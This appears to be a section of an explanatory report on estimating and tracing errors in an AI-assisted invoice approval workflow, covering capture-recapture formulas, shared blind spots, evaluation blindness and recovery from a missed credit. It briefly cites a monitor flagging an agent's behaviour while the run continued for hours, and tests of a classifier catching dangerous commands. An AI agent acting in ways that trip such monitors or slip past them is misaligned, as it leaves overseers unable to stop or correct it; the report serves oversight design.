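### Estimating the errors nobody found

If two people or systems look for errors independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many both missed. The mathematician George Pólya suggested this method for two proofreaders in 1975 (Klazar 2025, *Cardinalities in proofreading*).

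Suppose that for a month, people and detectors both check all 6,000 invoices without seeing each other's findings. People find 24 errors and detectors find 20, including 12 that people also found. The detectors found half of the errors that people found, so they probably found about half of all errors, which makes the total about 40. In general, if the two find *a* and *b* errors and have *c* in common, the estimate is

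*N* ≈ *ab* / *c* = 24 × 20 / 12 = 40

Together they found 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different errors, which leaves about eight that nobody has seen.

Chapman's version of the formula, (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)/(*c* + 1) − 1, is a common alternative when the numbers are this small. It gives about 39 here.

Every finding counted in the estimate has to be a real error. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that false findings inflate the estimate because they add to one list but not to the overlap. If five of the detectors' 20 findings were false alarms, the correct estimate would be 24 × 15 / 12 = 30.

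#### Why shared blind spots make the estimate too low

The formula assumes that an error one side misses is no harder than average for the other to find. Suppose there were 60 errors, and 20 of them were credits on pages that failed to load for both the detectors and the review screen, so neither detectors nor people could find them. If people found 60% of the other 40 and detectors found 50%, the counts would still be 24, 20 and 12. The formula would estimate 40 errors with eight unseen, but the true number unseen would be 28.

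The total number of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test is known, so the test can serve as a check on the formula. From the overlap between what the testers caught and what the classifier caught, the formula would estimate 978 dangerous commands, including 35 that neither caught. The actual total was 1,053, and both missed 110 of them.

Different AI models can also miss the same things. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four models search companies' annual reports for numerical limits in their loan agreements. Other models then read 220 of the reports in which all four had found no limit, and found a limit in 16 of them. Gun estimates that all four models missed the limit in about one in eight of the reports that contained one.

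All 16 misses came from rules that the four models shared, such as the rule that decided which passages they received. A company that sends an invoice to a person only when two detectors disagree would miss errors like these.

Software engineers have used the two-finder method since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, propose a correction based on past experience. The invoice company could calculate its own correction by planting a known number of errors and comparing the formula's estimate with that number.

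The method fails if reviewers see only the invoices that detectors flag. Every error the reviewers find is then already on the detectors' list, so the formula always estimates that the detectors missed no errors.

The estimate can also be too high if people mostly find one kind of error and detectors another, because the overlap is then small.

### Which figures from the records to trust

Decision records contain plenty of numbers without any extra testing, but most need care:

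| Figure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | What the agent gets wrong | They leave out errors that reviewers miss or don't correct |
| Reversals of approved payments | Errors that passed the gate | They rise when people start looking harder |
| Time spent | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the invoice | The invoice may be open while the reviewer does something else |
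| Errors found later | Kinds of error the gate tends to miss | Recent months look better than they are |
| Approval rate | Very little without the number of actual errors | A careful reviewer and a careless one can both approve 99% |
| Reviewer's confidence | Very little | People are often confident after missing an error |

Counting edits underestimates how much reviewers notice. The experts in *EduPanel* often disagreed with a planted error but rarely changed their own rating. An accounts clerk might similarly notice a €2 discrepancy and decide it isn't worth correcting. A "noticed, not corrected" button would record these cases.

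If suppliers typically take six weeks to report a wrong payment, last month's payments will look almost perfect because most of the errors haven't been reported yet. To compare months fairly, the company should count the errors found within a fixed period after each payment, such as 90 days. This count will still understate overpayments, because suppliers have less reason to report them.

Faster reviews aren't necessarily more accurate, as the display experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed.

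### When the measurement itself fails

The test programme can also fail without anyone noticing. GAO found that US airports had not sent complete results of their fake-threat tests to the national database in any year it examined. Incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploads caused the gaps, which limited how far the security agency could use the results to improve training.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title for cases in which a measurement looks the same whether or not the system is failing, and no other signal reveals the difference. One example is Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting software, which reported shortfalls that didn't exist. The Post Office treated its figures as fact, and the errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran branches.

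Bajaj distinguishes two kinds of blindness:

- **Incidental blindness** means that the available data would reveal the failure, but nobody has set up the right check. A missed credit that appears on the original invoice is an example.
- **Structural blindness** means that nothing in the available data would reveal the failure. If a supplier agreed to a credit by phone and nobody wrote it down, the company needs new evidence, such as a statement from the supplier.

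Of the 36 public incidents that Bajaj collected, 19 (53%) set off no alert, and people discovered them through audits, manual reviews or complaints. Five of the 36 were failures of the evaluation itself, and those five took a median of 30 days to discover.

The incidents come from sources such as court documents and regulators' files, which favour severe cases, so the 53% isn't an estimate for AI systems in general. Bajaj alone labelled the incidents. A second person later checked 20 of them and agreed on the type of failure in every case, but the agreement didn't cover whether the failures were silent.

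In the invoice workflow, the program that plants errors might crash while the dashboard still shows last month's detection rate of 50%. The dashboard should therefore show how many errors the program planted and when it planted the last one. The company can also run a script that approves everything, which should produce a detection rate of 0%. This applies the idea behind Wu's sabotage validation to the test itself.

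### Following one missed error

Suppose a random re-examination finds that the company overpaid a supplier called Lindner Tools by €150 ten weeks ago. The invoice listed a credit, the agent overlooked it, and a reviewer approved the payment. Getting the €150 back would settle this invoice, but the same cause may have affected others.

#### Finding where it started

The company starts with the original invoice and compares it with the stored output of each step. The credit is on the PDF but missing from the extracted values, so the error first appeared at extraction. The decision record shows that the workflow used a new version of the PDF reader. When the company runs the old version on the same file, the credit appears. The new version drops the right-hand column when a supplier prints its totals in two columns.

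The evidence snapshot shows why the gate didn't help. If the credit was visible on the review screen, the reviewer overlooked it, and a better layout might help. If the screen used the same faulty reader, no reviewer could have seen the credit.

#### Stopping more payments

As soon as the company suspects a problem with the new reader, it should hold the payments that the reader processed. It also has to cancel approvals that haven't yet been carried out.

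Stopping an agent can take longer than noticing a problem. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Whoever discovers an error in the invoice workflow should be able to pause the release step immediately.

#### Finding the other payments

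The workflow handled 14,000 invoices in ten weeks. Checking them all by hand would take about 467 hours. The company has the original files, so it can instead run both versions of the reader on every invoice and compare the results. If the results differ on 35 invoices from six suppliers, a person can check those in 70 minutes.

Searching only for Lindner Tools would have missed the other five suppliers. A statistical detector would probably have missed the problem too, because it affected only one invoice every two nights.

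The records show that reviewers at the gate corrected 12 of the 35 wrong amounts, about a third, before payment. Those 12 edits were also an early sign of the fault, and someone who grouped edits by reason each week might have found it much sooner.

#### Reversing or compensating

The other 23 payments have already left the company's account, so the company can't undo them by restoring an old checkpoint. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses a similar problem in databases by splitting a long operation into a sequence of smaller transactions. Either all of them finish, or the system runs compensating transactions to amend the ones that did.

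Compensation doesn't erase what happened, because other people and programs may already have acted on the earlier steps. After an overpayment, the company can compensate by requesting a refund or deducting €150 from the next payment. It may also have to correct its accounts, its tax records and the purchase order.

A saga starts compensating when the operation can't finish. A silent error doesn't trigger compensation, because every step seems to succeed, so a person has to start it. It helps to write down a compensating action for each step in advance.

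Compensating actions can also go wrong. If one employee requests a refund while another deducts the €150 from the next invoice, Lindner Tools loses €150. Each correction should therefore go through the gate, link to the original payment and have its own idempotency key.

#### Adding a tested check

Going back to the old PDF reader fixes the immediate fault, but the next update could introduce a similar one. A more lasting check would be to read every invoice with two different PDF readers and hold the payment if their outputs show different credits.

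The 35 known invoices are a poor test of this check, because the company found them by comparing two readers. A better test uses new invoices with layouts that none of the six suppliers use, prepared by someone who didn't write the check. The test set should also include correct invoices to measure false alarms.

Finally, the company can add two-column credits to the errors it seeds for reviewers, because only the reviewers can catch these credits if the new check fails.
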